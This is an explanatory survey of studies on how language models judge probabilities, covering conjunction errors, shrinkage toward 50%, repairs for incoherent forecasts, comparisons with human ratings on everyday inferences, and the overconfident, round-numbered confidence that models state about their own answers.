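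Early tests on language models used the Linda problem itself. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. A correct answer from a later model is only weak evidence that it avoids the error, because it may have learned from the many texts that contain the problem and its solution. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have some occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the famous version and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the correct option an average probability of 2% to 3%. Each set of 500 runs repeats a single problem, so the results don't measure how often Jev makes this error in general.

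Imannezhad and colleagues used a larger and less familiar set of questions. Shortly before the 2020 American election, Huang and colleagues had asked people how likely Trump or Biden was to win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these participants, giving it the person's age, gender, education and home state. Each participant answered 78 questions, as did GPT-5 in each run.

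| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which it was judged likelier than both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% |
| Average gap from 100%: Trump or Biden wins a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average gap from 100%: the four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

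Anyone who gave 50% to each of the four results in two states would reach a total of 200%, a gap of 100 points from the correct total of 100%. People's average gap was 125 points, more than even complete shrinkage toward 50% can produce. Many participants must have given the four mutually exclusive results an average probability above 50%.

GPT-5's near-perfect totals may partly reflect its access to earlier answers. It had access to its last seven questions and answers, a limit chosen to imitate human memory. All six questions about single states came at the start, so they fitted within that limit. A model with access to its earlier answer of 62% for Trump in Ohio can subtract to get 38% for Biden. The single-state answers were no longer available for most of the combined questions, where GPT-5 made its errors. Imannezhad and colleagues expected memory to matter little but did not vary its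 length.

GPT-5 runs with more conjunction errors also had more errors on "or" questions, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. The researchers see a resemblance to an early theory that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, where the order of considering two events affects the answer. That theory allows the probability of "A and B" to exceed the probability of A or of B, but never both. They add that the correlation may be an artefact of GPT-5's low error rate.

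The addition rule could produce the same link. Suppose GPT-5 gives A 60%, B 30%, and "A and B" 33%, which is 3 points higher than B alone. If it then calculates "A or B" by the addition rule, it gets 60 + 30 − 33 = 57%, which is 3 points lower than A alone. Each conjunction error would create an equal error on the "or" question, so the two error rates would match, as they nearly did.

GPT-5's conjunction errors fell further, to 12.9%, in a control run about unnamed candidates in 2028, so the presence of the 2020 election result in its training data doesn't explain its low error rate.

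In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) put each question in a separate call so that earlier answers could not help the model. One experiment used 20 new character sketches. In one of them, Tomasz, 34, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird species he sees. The models gave probabilities that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck (B) and that he drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club (A and B). Jhang subtracted the probability of B from that of "A and B". If a model's probabilities are coherent, the result should never be above zero. In another condition, the models answered all the questions about a sketch in a single call.

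| Average of P(A and B) − P(B), in points | Separate calls | One call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |

The two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, commit the fallacy on average when asked the questions separately. The commercial models don't, but there can still be violations on individual sketches when the average is near zero. An average near zero is also too high if some truck drivers like Tomasz don't belong to a club.

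Equal shrinkage of every answer doesn't account for these figures. It preserves order, so it can't make the average positive. If GPT-6.1 Sol's single-call answers are correct, shrinking a gap of 3.9 points to 1.4 would require d to be about 0.32, and no event would get an average answer below 32%. But GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% to Tomasz being a truck driver in a birdwatching club. Something raises the conjunction in particular when the model judges it alone. The most obvious explanation is that the sketch matches half of the statement well.

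### From two outcomes to many

Shrinkage makes a different prediction for an event and its opposite. Their right probabilities are p and 1−p, and adding the two average judgements gives

(1−2d)p + d + (1−2d)(1−p) + d = 1.

The event loses exactly what its opposite gains. A forecaster can therefore hedge heavily and still pass this test every time.

With k outcomes, of which exactly one must happen, the right probabilities also sum to 1, but there are now k fixed amounts:

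(1−2d) + kd = 1 + (k−2)d.

If d is 0.083, the stated probabilities of three outcomes sum to 108%, those of five to 125% and those of ten to 167%. The effect is largest in long lists because most of their outcomes are unlikely, and shrinkage toward 50% raises the probability of every unlikely outcome.

Costello and Watts also show that when a question splits an event into n parts, the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole, by (n−1)d on average. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, the sum for three parts exceeded the whole by 15 percentage points, which implies that d is 0.075, close to the value in the worked example. Tversky and Koehler explained this gap by saying that naming the parts draws attention to them. They needed a separate assumption to explain why the probabilities of an event and its opposite still sum to 100%, whereas the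 noise model predicts both results.

Checking whether probabilities add up to 100% does not detect every kind of shrinkage. A person who knows nothing about three outcomes may start from one third for each rather than one half, and a pull toward one third leaves the total at 100%. Jhang asked four models, including Qwen3-8B, about each of three outcomes in a separate call. The totals averaged 100.3%, although individual answers were off by about 8 points on average. This rules out a strong common pull toward 50% on those problems, but not a pull toward one third.

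A tendency to favour "yes" raises the sum of the probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite. If the model adds c to every answer, the two sum to 1 + 2c instead of 1. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, a 2024 study of pooled forecasts from language models by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, described this tendency as acquiescence, the survey researchers' term for agreeing with whatever statement an interviewer puts forward.

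Asking the reversed question is therefore a good way to separate the two biases. Spiro's older models gave forecasts that were 7 to 14 points too high on average. A preference for "yes" could explain this, but so could a pull toward 50% if most of the events didn't happen. If the cause was a preference for "yes", the same models should also be 7 to 14 points too high on the opposite questions, and the probabilities in each pair should sum to between 114% and 128% on average. If the cause was a pull toward 50%, they should sum to 100%.

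### Contradictions between GPT-5.1's forecasts

Yuan and colleagues measured such contradictions in the web-searching GPT-5.1 system on which extremizing failed. The system answered each question independently, with a separate search, so it couldn't copy or subtract from an earlier answer.

For an event and its opposite, the researchers added the two forecasts, subtracted 1, and squared the result. The average was 0.047. They did the same for partitions, which are sets of at least three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and got 0.224. Taking square roots shows that the sums typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points for opposites and 47 for partitions.

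Shrinkage could contribute to the partition gaps, but it predicts no gap for opposites. The main alternative explanation is random error. The researchers also averaged ten runs of each question to separate random error from any error common to all runs. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the random part of the squared error to a tenth and leaves the common part unchanged, so the squared error drops by nine tenths of its random part.

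| Average squared gap | Single runs | Average of ten runs | Implied random part | Implied common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Partition | 0.224 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.171 |

Random variation accounts for about 85% of the squared error on opposites but only 24% on partitions. The common part of the error corresponds to a typical gap of 8 points for opposites and 41 points for partitions.

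A tendency to favour "yes" may explain some of the remaining error for opposites. If it explained all of it and was the same on every question, it would add about 4 points to each forecast, or 21 points across a partition of five outcomes. That is about half of the typical gap, and shrinkage with a d of about 0.07 could supply the rest. This is only an illustration, because partitions varied in size and a squared gap doesn't show whether a total was too high or too low. However, reducing every forecast by the same small proportion lowered the partition error by 20%, which suggests that the totals were usually too high.

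Negative wording also seems to cause errors. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score on a question and its opposite, because the errors are identical. GPT-5.1 did worse on the opposites, scoring 0.176 against 0.152 on the original questions. Occasionally answering the wrong side of a question could produce large errors. If the model gave 90% both to an event and to its opposite, the squared gap would be 0.64. Seven such pairs in every hundred would account for almost all of the average squared gap of 0.047.

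Yuan and colleagues also tested series of questions in which each event implies the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. The forecast for the easier condition should never be lower than the forecast for the harder one. GPT-5.1 broke this rule by an average of 1.9 points per pair of neighboring questions, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Uniform shrinkage can't cause these errors either, because it never reverses the order of two probabilities.

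### Repairing the numbers

The simplest way to make the probabilities for a list of outcomes add up to 100% is to divide each one by their total, but this can make them less accurate if shrinkage caused the problem. For example, if the correct probabilities of five outcomes are 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and d is 0.083, the average judgements are 58.3% for the most likely outcome and 16.7% for each of the others, which add up to 125%. Dividing by 1.25 gives 46.7% and 13.3%. The probability of the most likely outcome is now 13 points too low instead of 2, and the sum of the squared errors has risen from 0.018 to 0.022.

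Subtracting 5 percentage points from each answer works better. It gives one answer of 53.3% and four of 11.7%, and reduces the sum of squared errors to 0.006. This method is called projection, and it replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set. Projection never worsens the total Brier score of the related questions, because the actual outcomes are a consistent set of zeros and ones. Zhu and Griffiths cite a similar theorem by Leitgeb and Pettigrew, that for any inconsistent set of probabilities there is a consistent set closer to the truth.

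But projection can worsen a particular forecast. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the right values are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now 5 points too high. The two forecasts conflict, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one rests on better evidence.

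This is why the smaller model that Yuan and colleagues trained takes both GPT-5.1's numbers and its written reasons as input. The smaller model answers yes or no to each question in a group of about seven on average. Its revised forecast for each question is its token probability for "yes" divided by the sum of its token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in squared gaps, opposites and partitions together | Change in ladder errors |
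|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Negative figures are improvements, and the Brier scores cover only the original questions. Projection removed every contradiction and still improved the forecasts slightly. Accuracy fell only when GPT-5.1 received the forecasts and the rules and had to reconcile them itself. It reached perfect consistency by moving some forecasts in the wrong direction.

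Jhang found a similar loss of accuracy in the problems with three outcomes. After rescaling, the average error was 8.7 points when the instructions required the three probabilities to sum to 100%, and 7.4 points when they didn't. Asking about each outcome in a separate call lowered the error to 7.0 points, not a clear further improvement. Neither change clearly increased how often the models gave the correct outcome the highest probability.

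Variants of the trained model show that its gain in accuracy had little to do with consistency. A variant trained without any reward for consistency removed only 52% of the squared gaps, but its Brier score improved by 9.7%, about as much as the original model's. Another variant read ten runs of one question instead of a group of related questions, and its score still improved by 8.9%. The variant that did not see GPT-5.1's reasons removed 82% of the squared gaps but gained little accuracy.

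## Everyday inferences where models avoid the middle

Claims that models hedge come mostly from forecasts such as o3's, which seemed too close to 50%. Models show the reverse pattern on questions about everyday life. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models what was likely to follow from ordinary situations. The models rarely answered in the middle of the scale, where people often did.

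### From a highway accident to a number

One example is an accident on a highway. Traffic was probably worse than usual, but drivers may have heard the news and taken another road. Traffic is unlikely to have been largely unaffected, but someone may have moved the cars within minutes. A reader who knows only that there was an accident can call each outcome likely or unlikely but can't rule either out.

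Kamath and colleagues built their questions from COPA, a 2011 test of common sense with 1,000 handwritten items. In one item, a drought occurred in a region, and the test-taker must choose what happened as a result: the crops perished, or the water became contaminated. COPA's writers meant both effects to be possible and one to be clearly more plausible. Kamath and colleagues left out the items about causes, randomly chose 105 of those about effects, and asked about each effect separately. They called the resulting 210 inferences ProbCOPA.

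The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers, who each rated up to 30 inferences on a slider from 0 ("definitely not the effect") to 100 ("definitely the effect"). A guide below the slider labelled 16–34 "unlikely", 35–49 "somewhat unlikely", exactly 50 a "totally even chance", 51–65 "somewhat likely" and 66–84 "likely". After the researchers removed people who had failed more than one attention check, each inference had 25 to 30 ratings.

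The eight models were Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. All are reasoning models from 2025 that, like o3, write out their reasoning before answering. They received the same scale and guide. Each model answered every inference 30 times, for a total of 6,300 answers per model.

### Three peaks and two

When people's ratings of all 210 inferences are pooled, they peak near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many ratings in between. But the ratings of a single inference nearly always have just one peak. A statistical test found no inference on which people split into separate groups, although with about 28 ratings per inference it could have missed a small split. So a median near the middle usually doesn't come from half the people answering 5 and the other half 95.

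The models' pooled answers have only two peaks, one low and one high. GPT-5 was the least extreme of the eight models, but it also rarely gave a number in the very middle. Where people rated an effect as very likely or very unlikely, the models' median answers were close to theirs. Between those extremes, every model's medians matched people's poorly. People's medians were reproducible in that range. A second group of 30 people rated 30 of the inferences and gave similar medians across the whole scale, and the two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98.

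Kamath and colleagues also compared whole sets of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which the answers in one set must move to match the other. By this measure too, the models were closest to people at the ends of the scale and furthest away in the middle. Part of this pattern arises because the distance, unlike the gap between medians, also depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose people's ratings of an inference spread evenly from 40 to 80. A model that answers 60 every time has the right median, yet its distance is 10 points. If people's ratings spread evenly from 90 to 100, a model that always answers 95 has a distance of only 2.5. People disagreed most about inferences with medians near the middle, so a model whose answers vary little will have a larger distance there even when its median is right.

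The models' answers did vary less than people's, on all 210 inferences for Gemini 3 and on almost all of them for the other models. The researchers measured variation with differential entropy, which equals the logarithm of *w* for answers spread evenly over *w* points. Two 5-point-wide clusters at opposite ends of the scale therefore count as equally varied as one 10-point-wide cluster, although their ordinary variance would be far larger.

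### More thinking, more randomness, more characters

Kamath and colleagues tried to close the gap on a random sample of 30 inferences, first by letting the models reason more. They raised the reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and switched most of the other models from low to high effort. No model's median answer changed significantly on any of the 30 inferences.

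They also raised the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. The answers became more varied, and for some models they moved closer to people's answers. But many replies turned into endless strings of random tokens before the variation reached the human level.

In another attempt, each model played a different character for each of its 30 answers, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit or a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa. A second set of characters had personality traits instead of biographies. Some models' answers varied slightly more, but none varied as much as people's answers. The pooled answers of all eight models were closer to the original raters' answers than any single model's were, but the fresh group of people was closer still.

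Kamath and colleagues separately tested Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which gave almost the same number every time. For a typical inference, all 30 of its answers were identical, even at high effort. It also wrote almost no reasoning. At low and medium effort every reply was 10 tokens long, and at high effort only about 20% of replies came with a reasoning summary. The researchers speculate that the model, or software around it, had classed the questions as too simple to need reasoning, and they left the model out of their main results. Their figures for Opus 4.6 measure only how much its answers varied, so they don't show whether it avoids the middle.

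The other models' written reasoning was longer, on average, for inferences that people disagreed about. The link with how long people took to answer was weaker. Grok 4.1 Fast does not return its reasoning, which leaves seven models:

| Model | Rank correlation of reasoning length with people's disagreement | With people's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
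| Kimi K2 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The researchers also read 100 of these reasoning texts and found that 90 included other ways things could have gone. For the inference from "The tire on my bike was flat" to "I pumped air into the tire", Kimi K2's reasoning included the possibilities that the owner might replace the tube, take the bike to a shop or not fix it at all. The models' reasoning therefore contains grounds for a middling answer, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its number.

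### Distance from people is not error

Kamath and colleagues connect their result with earlier findings that models are overconfident. Showing overconfidence in the strict sense requires a record of outcomes, which ProbCOPA lacks. Nobody can look up, for example, what happened to traffic after an accident on an unnamed highway. The rules of probability can't reveal overconfidence here either, because both effects in a COPA item could happen, or neither could, so their probabilities need not sum to 1.

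A mild pull toward 50% in people's ratings can't explain a large gap between people and models in the middle of the scale, although people's ratings could still be the ones that are wrong. In Costello and Watts' noise model, people who misread 8% of their memories would turn a right answer of 95% into an average of about 88%. The same noise would turn 65% into 63%, a small change in the range where people and models differ most. To turn a right answer of 80% into an average of 60%, people would have to misread a third of their memories.

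Some people who answered 50 may have meant that they had no idea. ProbCOPA's guide should discourage this, because it describes 50 as an even chance, and such answers wouldn't explain the many ratings between the peaks. A follow-up question could show how many people still used 50 this way. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances.

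Even if the models know more than people do, that doesn't justify their more extreme probabilities in ProbCOPA. A well-informed forecaster should be more extreme, but here everyone gets the same single sentence. Wide reading might improve an estimate of how often accidents slow traffic, but it gives no information about this particular accident, so even an expert should stay at the base rate.

Models may also remember the questions. COPA has been public since 2011, and Kamath and colleagues accept that most models have probably trained on it. Its answer key marks one effect in each pair as more plausible. A model that had memorized the key could rate the marked effects high and the others low, producing two peaks and an empty middle. Kamath and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since their question differs from the original. Newly written situations would be the best test, because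 the marked effect in the existing ones is also the more likely one, so a model could rate it higher from either memory or good judgement.

### Thirty people and one model

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for human ratings, separates differences in what raters believe from inconsistency in how each rater expresses a belief. Thirty people answering a question about droughts or bicycles draw on different experience, so the ProbCOPA ratings mix both kinds of variation. Thirty answers from one model all come from the same trained network, so they contain only something like the second kind. On this view, it's unsurprising that the model's answers vary less.

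That objection would be decisive if individual people were consistent, but they aren't. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, analysed four experiments in which people answered each question three times. Three experiments were about the weather in England and the fourth about future events such as an early British election. In the first, the variance of a person's answers to one question was about

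0.372 × *m*(1 − *m*) − 0.026,

where *m* is the person's average answer. An average of 0.5 gives a variance of 0.067, which is a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. An average of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of only 9 points. The equations for the other three experiments imply 17 to 24 points at 0.5 and 7 to 9 at 0.9. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, also found that the same person's answers vary, in judgements about causes and effects, and concluded that the variation was more than noise.

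If ProbCOPA's raters were similar, one person's ratings of a middling inference would scatter by roughly 20 points if they rated it 30 times with no memory of earlier ratings. A model that gives nearly the same number every time would then be more consistent than one person, as well as more uniform than a crowd. This can't be confirmed from ProbCOPA, because nobody rated the same inference twice. Asking people to rate some inferences again after a delay would separate disagreement between people from each person's inconsistency.

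The same scatter may explain why people did not closely agree on a middling value for any inference in ProbCOPA. Even if 30 people all believed that an effect had a 50% chance, their ratings would still spread widely. Comparing medians is therefore a strict test for the models, because the median of 28 ratings cancels out individual scatter. Suppose people's ratings of an inference run from 30 to 80, with several near 75 and a median of 55. A model that always answers 75 misses the median by 20 points, but one person picked at random would often miss it by as much.

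The pooled answers are better evidence because they compare individual answers from people with individual answers from models. People often give ratings in the middle of the scale, while the models seldom do. Averaging can't produce that difference. Differences of opinion among people could produce it only if none of the eight models, which come from at least seven developers, matched the people with middling opinions.

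### What the people practised

People had help that the models didn't get. Before the real task, they rated five practice examples that introduced the low, middle and high parts of the scale, and they got automatic feedback on whether each rating was acceptable. In one example, it had rained heavily overnight, and the possible effect was a sidewalk that was not fully dry in the early morning. Anyone who gave this a rating outside 66 to 99, including 100, got a correction and had to move the slider before continuing. The instructions also asked people to consider other possible effects and warned that "some situations will favor more uncertain responses".

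The models got no examples, no feedback and no warning. The request to consider other effects would probably have added little, since nine in ten of their reasoning texts did so anyway. The feedback could matter more, because people were rewarded for using the middle and penalised for certainty. Kamath and colleagues ran a second check with another 30 people and wording closer to the models' prompt, and the ratings hardly changed. But they kept the practice examples, so the check shows only that the wording made little difference to people who had practised. Adding the five examples and their acceptable ranges to the models' prompt would be an easy way to test whether the practice matters.

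Models seem to use rating scales differently from people, whatever the scale measures. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated sentences containing "even" or "only". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The model gave every "only" sentence the top rating, whichever way the scale ran. For probabilities, Jhang (2026) found in *Hearsay or Fact?* that asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made answers near 0% and 100% less common in every setup tested. An answer of 95 on ProbCOPA may therefore partly reflect a tendency to pick the strongest available rating.

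To find out whether a model can anticipate human disagreement, it is probably better to ask it directly than to sample its answers repeatedly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of predicting how people would split when labelling texts, for example as hate speech or not. They either asked the model what share of people would apply the label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the share came closer to the real split in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly selected texts, and in 98.3% on texts that divided people. ProbCOPA's method resembles the less successful one, since it samples a model repeatedly and treats the spread of its answers as a counterpart to the spread among people.

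Ni and colleagues also found that, on the divisive texts, models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers beat conventional assistants in only 18% of comparisons. They read a sample of cases where the two kinds of model disagreed, and found that the reasoning models mostly answered as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way. Conventional assistants predicted disagreement better when the prompt told them to reason step by step, so writing out reasoning may not be the problem in itself. ProbCOPA's main comparison includes only reasoning models, so it can't show whether conventional assistants also avoid the middle.

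Jhang has since tested newer models on all 105 situations, in the study of multiple estimates that included the birdwatching truck driver, to see how knowing an outcome changes a model's estimate. Jhang treated the human ratings as descriptions of what people say, not as correct probabilities. In one condition, the prompt states that the effect happened and then asks how likely it is. The answer should be close to 100%, which gives a standard for judging estimates at the top of the scale.

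Researchers would need everyday situations with known frequencies to test the middle of the scale. Traffic records, for instance, could show how often an accident on a given set of highways slows traffic within the hour. If traffic slowed after 60% of accidents, a model that answered 90% would be overconfident even if most people agreed with it.

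## Confidence in the model's own answers, given in a few high round numbers

A model answers a question, such as which of four countries joined a treaty first, and then states how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers can check the answer against an answer key, whereas they have no record of outcomes for everyday inferences.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. A model normally picks the option it considers most likely, so its confidence in that answer should seldom fall below 25%.

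In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly stated confidence in multiples of 5, usually between 80% and 100%. The models' accuracy was much lower. Across eight sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 52 percentage points for GPT-3 and 18 for GPT-4.

### Three numbers for most answers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tallied the numbers that newer models use. They gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects; the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K, which tests school mathematics; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty).

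The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

| Model | Commonest number | Share of answers given that number | Accuracy of those answers | Share of the top three numbers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 |
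| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 |

People round their probabilities too, but rounding alone doesn't account for these figures. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 allows 16 values from 25 to 100 and moves an answer by at most 2.5 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 10 percentage points below the probability it stated most often, and Qwen3-30B's was 29 points below.

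Users also learn little from the number a model states most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, and on 78% of all its answers. That implies it was right on about 76% of the answers it gave a lower number.

Dai and Wang may have marked some correct GSM8K answers wrong, which would exaggerate the overconfidence. They counted GPT-5.2 as solving only 78% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 75%, whereas the much older GPT-4 solved 93.6% when Xiong and colleagues had it reason step by step. But Gemini was also overconfident on MMLU, where it was right on 83% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100.

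Other researchers have found even more answers given at the top of the confidence scale. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, on a harder version of MMLU. Gemma stated a confidence of 100 for 292 of its 296 answers, and 60% of the 296 were right. Assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence for more than 90% of answers, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

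### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model's stated confidence can be fairly well calibrated but uninformative. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it stated 100% confidence in every answer. It got 93.6% right, so its average confidence was only 6.4 points too high, but a reader couldn't use the scores to choose which answers to check.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher stated confidence, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and random numbers score 0.5. GPT-4's unvarying 100% also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Only the order matters, so subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

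Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers can separate right answers from wrong ones better than asking it to state its confidence as a number. Xiong and colleagues took five answers from GPT-3.5 to each GSM8K problem and used the share that agreed as its confidence. The AUROC rose from 0.55 with stated confidence to 0.93 with this method, although the gain was smaller on most other question sets.

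Clustering also makes the usual calibration score unreliable. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The score is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers, all of them right, and 100% confidence in another 50, of which 45 are right. Both groups are off by 10 points. But if they share a bin, its average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the score is a perfect zero. A bin edge at 95% would separate the groups and raise the score to 10 points.

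Real answers show the same instability. In Dai and Wang's data, GPT-5.2's calibration score on MMLU was 8.2 points with ten bins of equal width and 10.2 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 5.1.

### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then varied the scale, converting each confidence rating to a fraction of the range before scoring it. For example, 19 on a scale from 0 to 20 counts as 95%. Their main measure compares the share of right answers that got high confidence with the share of wrong answers that did, and a larger gap is better. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divide the result by a measure of how well the model does the task. A ratio of 0 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it carries as much as expected from the model's performance.

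Across the six models and an older Llama, this ratio averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.82 from 0 to 20, and 0.76 from 0 to 100. All seven models did better on the 0 to 20 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale.

A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 numbers, as many as there are multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, so a model that rounds to the nearest 5 can make the same distinctions on either scale. But the choice of scale changed how evenly the models used the numbers. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings on MMLU were about as varied as if it had used three numbers equally often on the 0-to-100 scale and seven on the 0-to-20 scale.

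Dai and Wang contrast the 21 steps with research on people, which finds that rating scales work best with five to seven steps. But they tested no scales with 12 to 20 or 22 to 50 steps, so the best scale for models could have anywhere from 12 to 50.

In another experiment, the scale ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60, and the prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence at all. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that would normally state 50% should write 80. Starting at 20 made little difference, but starting at 60 cut GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.69. Its answers bunched up, with the middle 90% covering about 3 points, compared with about 12 on the full scale.

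Scales with unusual endpoints didn't remove the preference for round numbers either. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of 5 made up 77% of GPT-5.2's answers, compared with 94% on the usual scale. They would make up about 20% if the model used every number equally often. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of 5 made up 58% to 68% of the models' answers, and 9% to 21% of answers fell clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text.

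The paper's counts of which numbers the models used are more trustworthy than its scores for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because some of the scores conflict with the counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 to about 60% of its wrong answers, and no right answer can rank above those. That limits the model's AUROC to about 0.64 on any of the three question sets, yet the paper reports an average of 0.79. The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale was measured with a related score, so it needs independent replication.

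### The same answer from the model and from a user

A chat reaches the model as one text in which each turn is labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to test whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given an answer. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was. They tested six open models on MMLU, asking about all four options of each question one at a time.

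When the answer appeared as the model's own, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average. The difference ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3-30B. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the average difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases. Sycophancy can't explain these differences, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers.

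But the experiment doesn't show that models overrate the answers they actually choose by 18 points. Three of every four options were wrong, and the models would not have chosen most of them. If a model usually gets 75% of such questions right, an answer it chose deserves more confidence than an option picked at random. Some of the 18 points may therefore come from a reasonable inference based on a false record of the conversation. The wording also changed between the two versions, from "the answer" to "your answer". Comparing only the answers that each model chose unprompted, with the same wording in both versions, would give a better estimate.

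The stated probabilities were too high even for users' answers. Exactly one of the four options is right, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. A tendency to agree with whatever answer is shown could raise the total for four options above 200%, but a pull toward 50% could not.

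Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing a model its own answer as if a user had written it. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tried something similar. They took a model's answer from one conversation and asked about it in another as a "possible answer". Of the prompts they tested on GPT-4, this one gave the most consistent improvement over simply asking for an answer and a confidence.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

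Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model's stated confidence is closer to an estimate of being right or to a readiness to stand by its answer. The study covered seven models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model answered a question. In a separate call, it saw its answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right. In another call, which did not include the rating, it chose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

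Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well they separated answers the model gave to the user from those it withheld. The second AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average. Token probabilities, which Kumaran had adjusted using other questions, predicted both outcomes about equally well.

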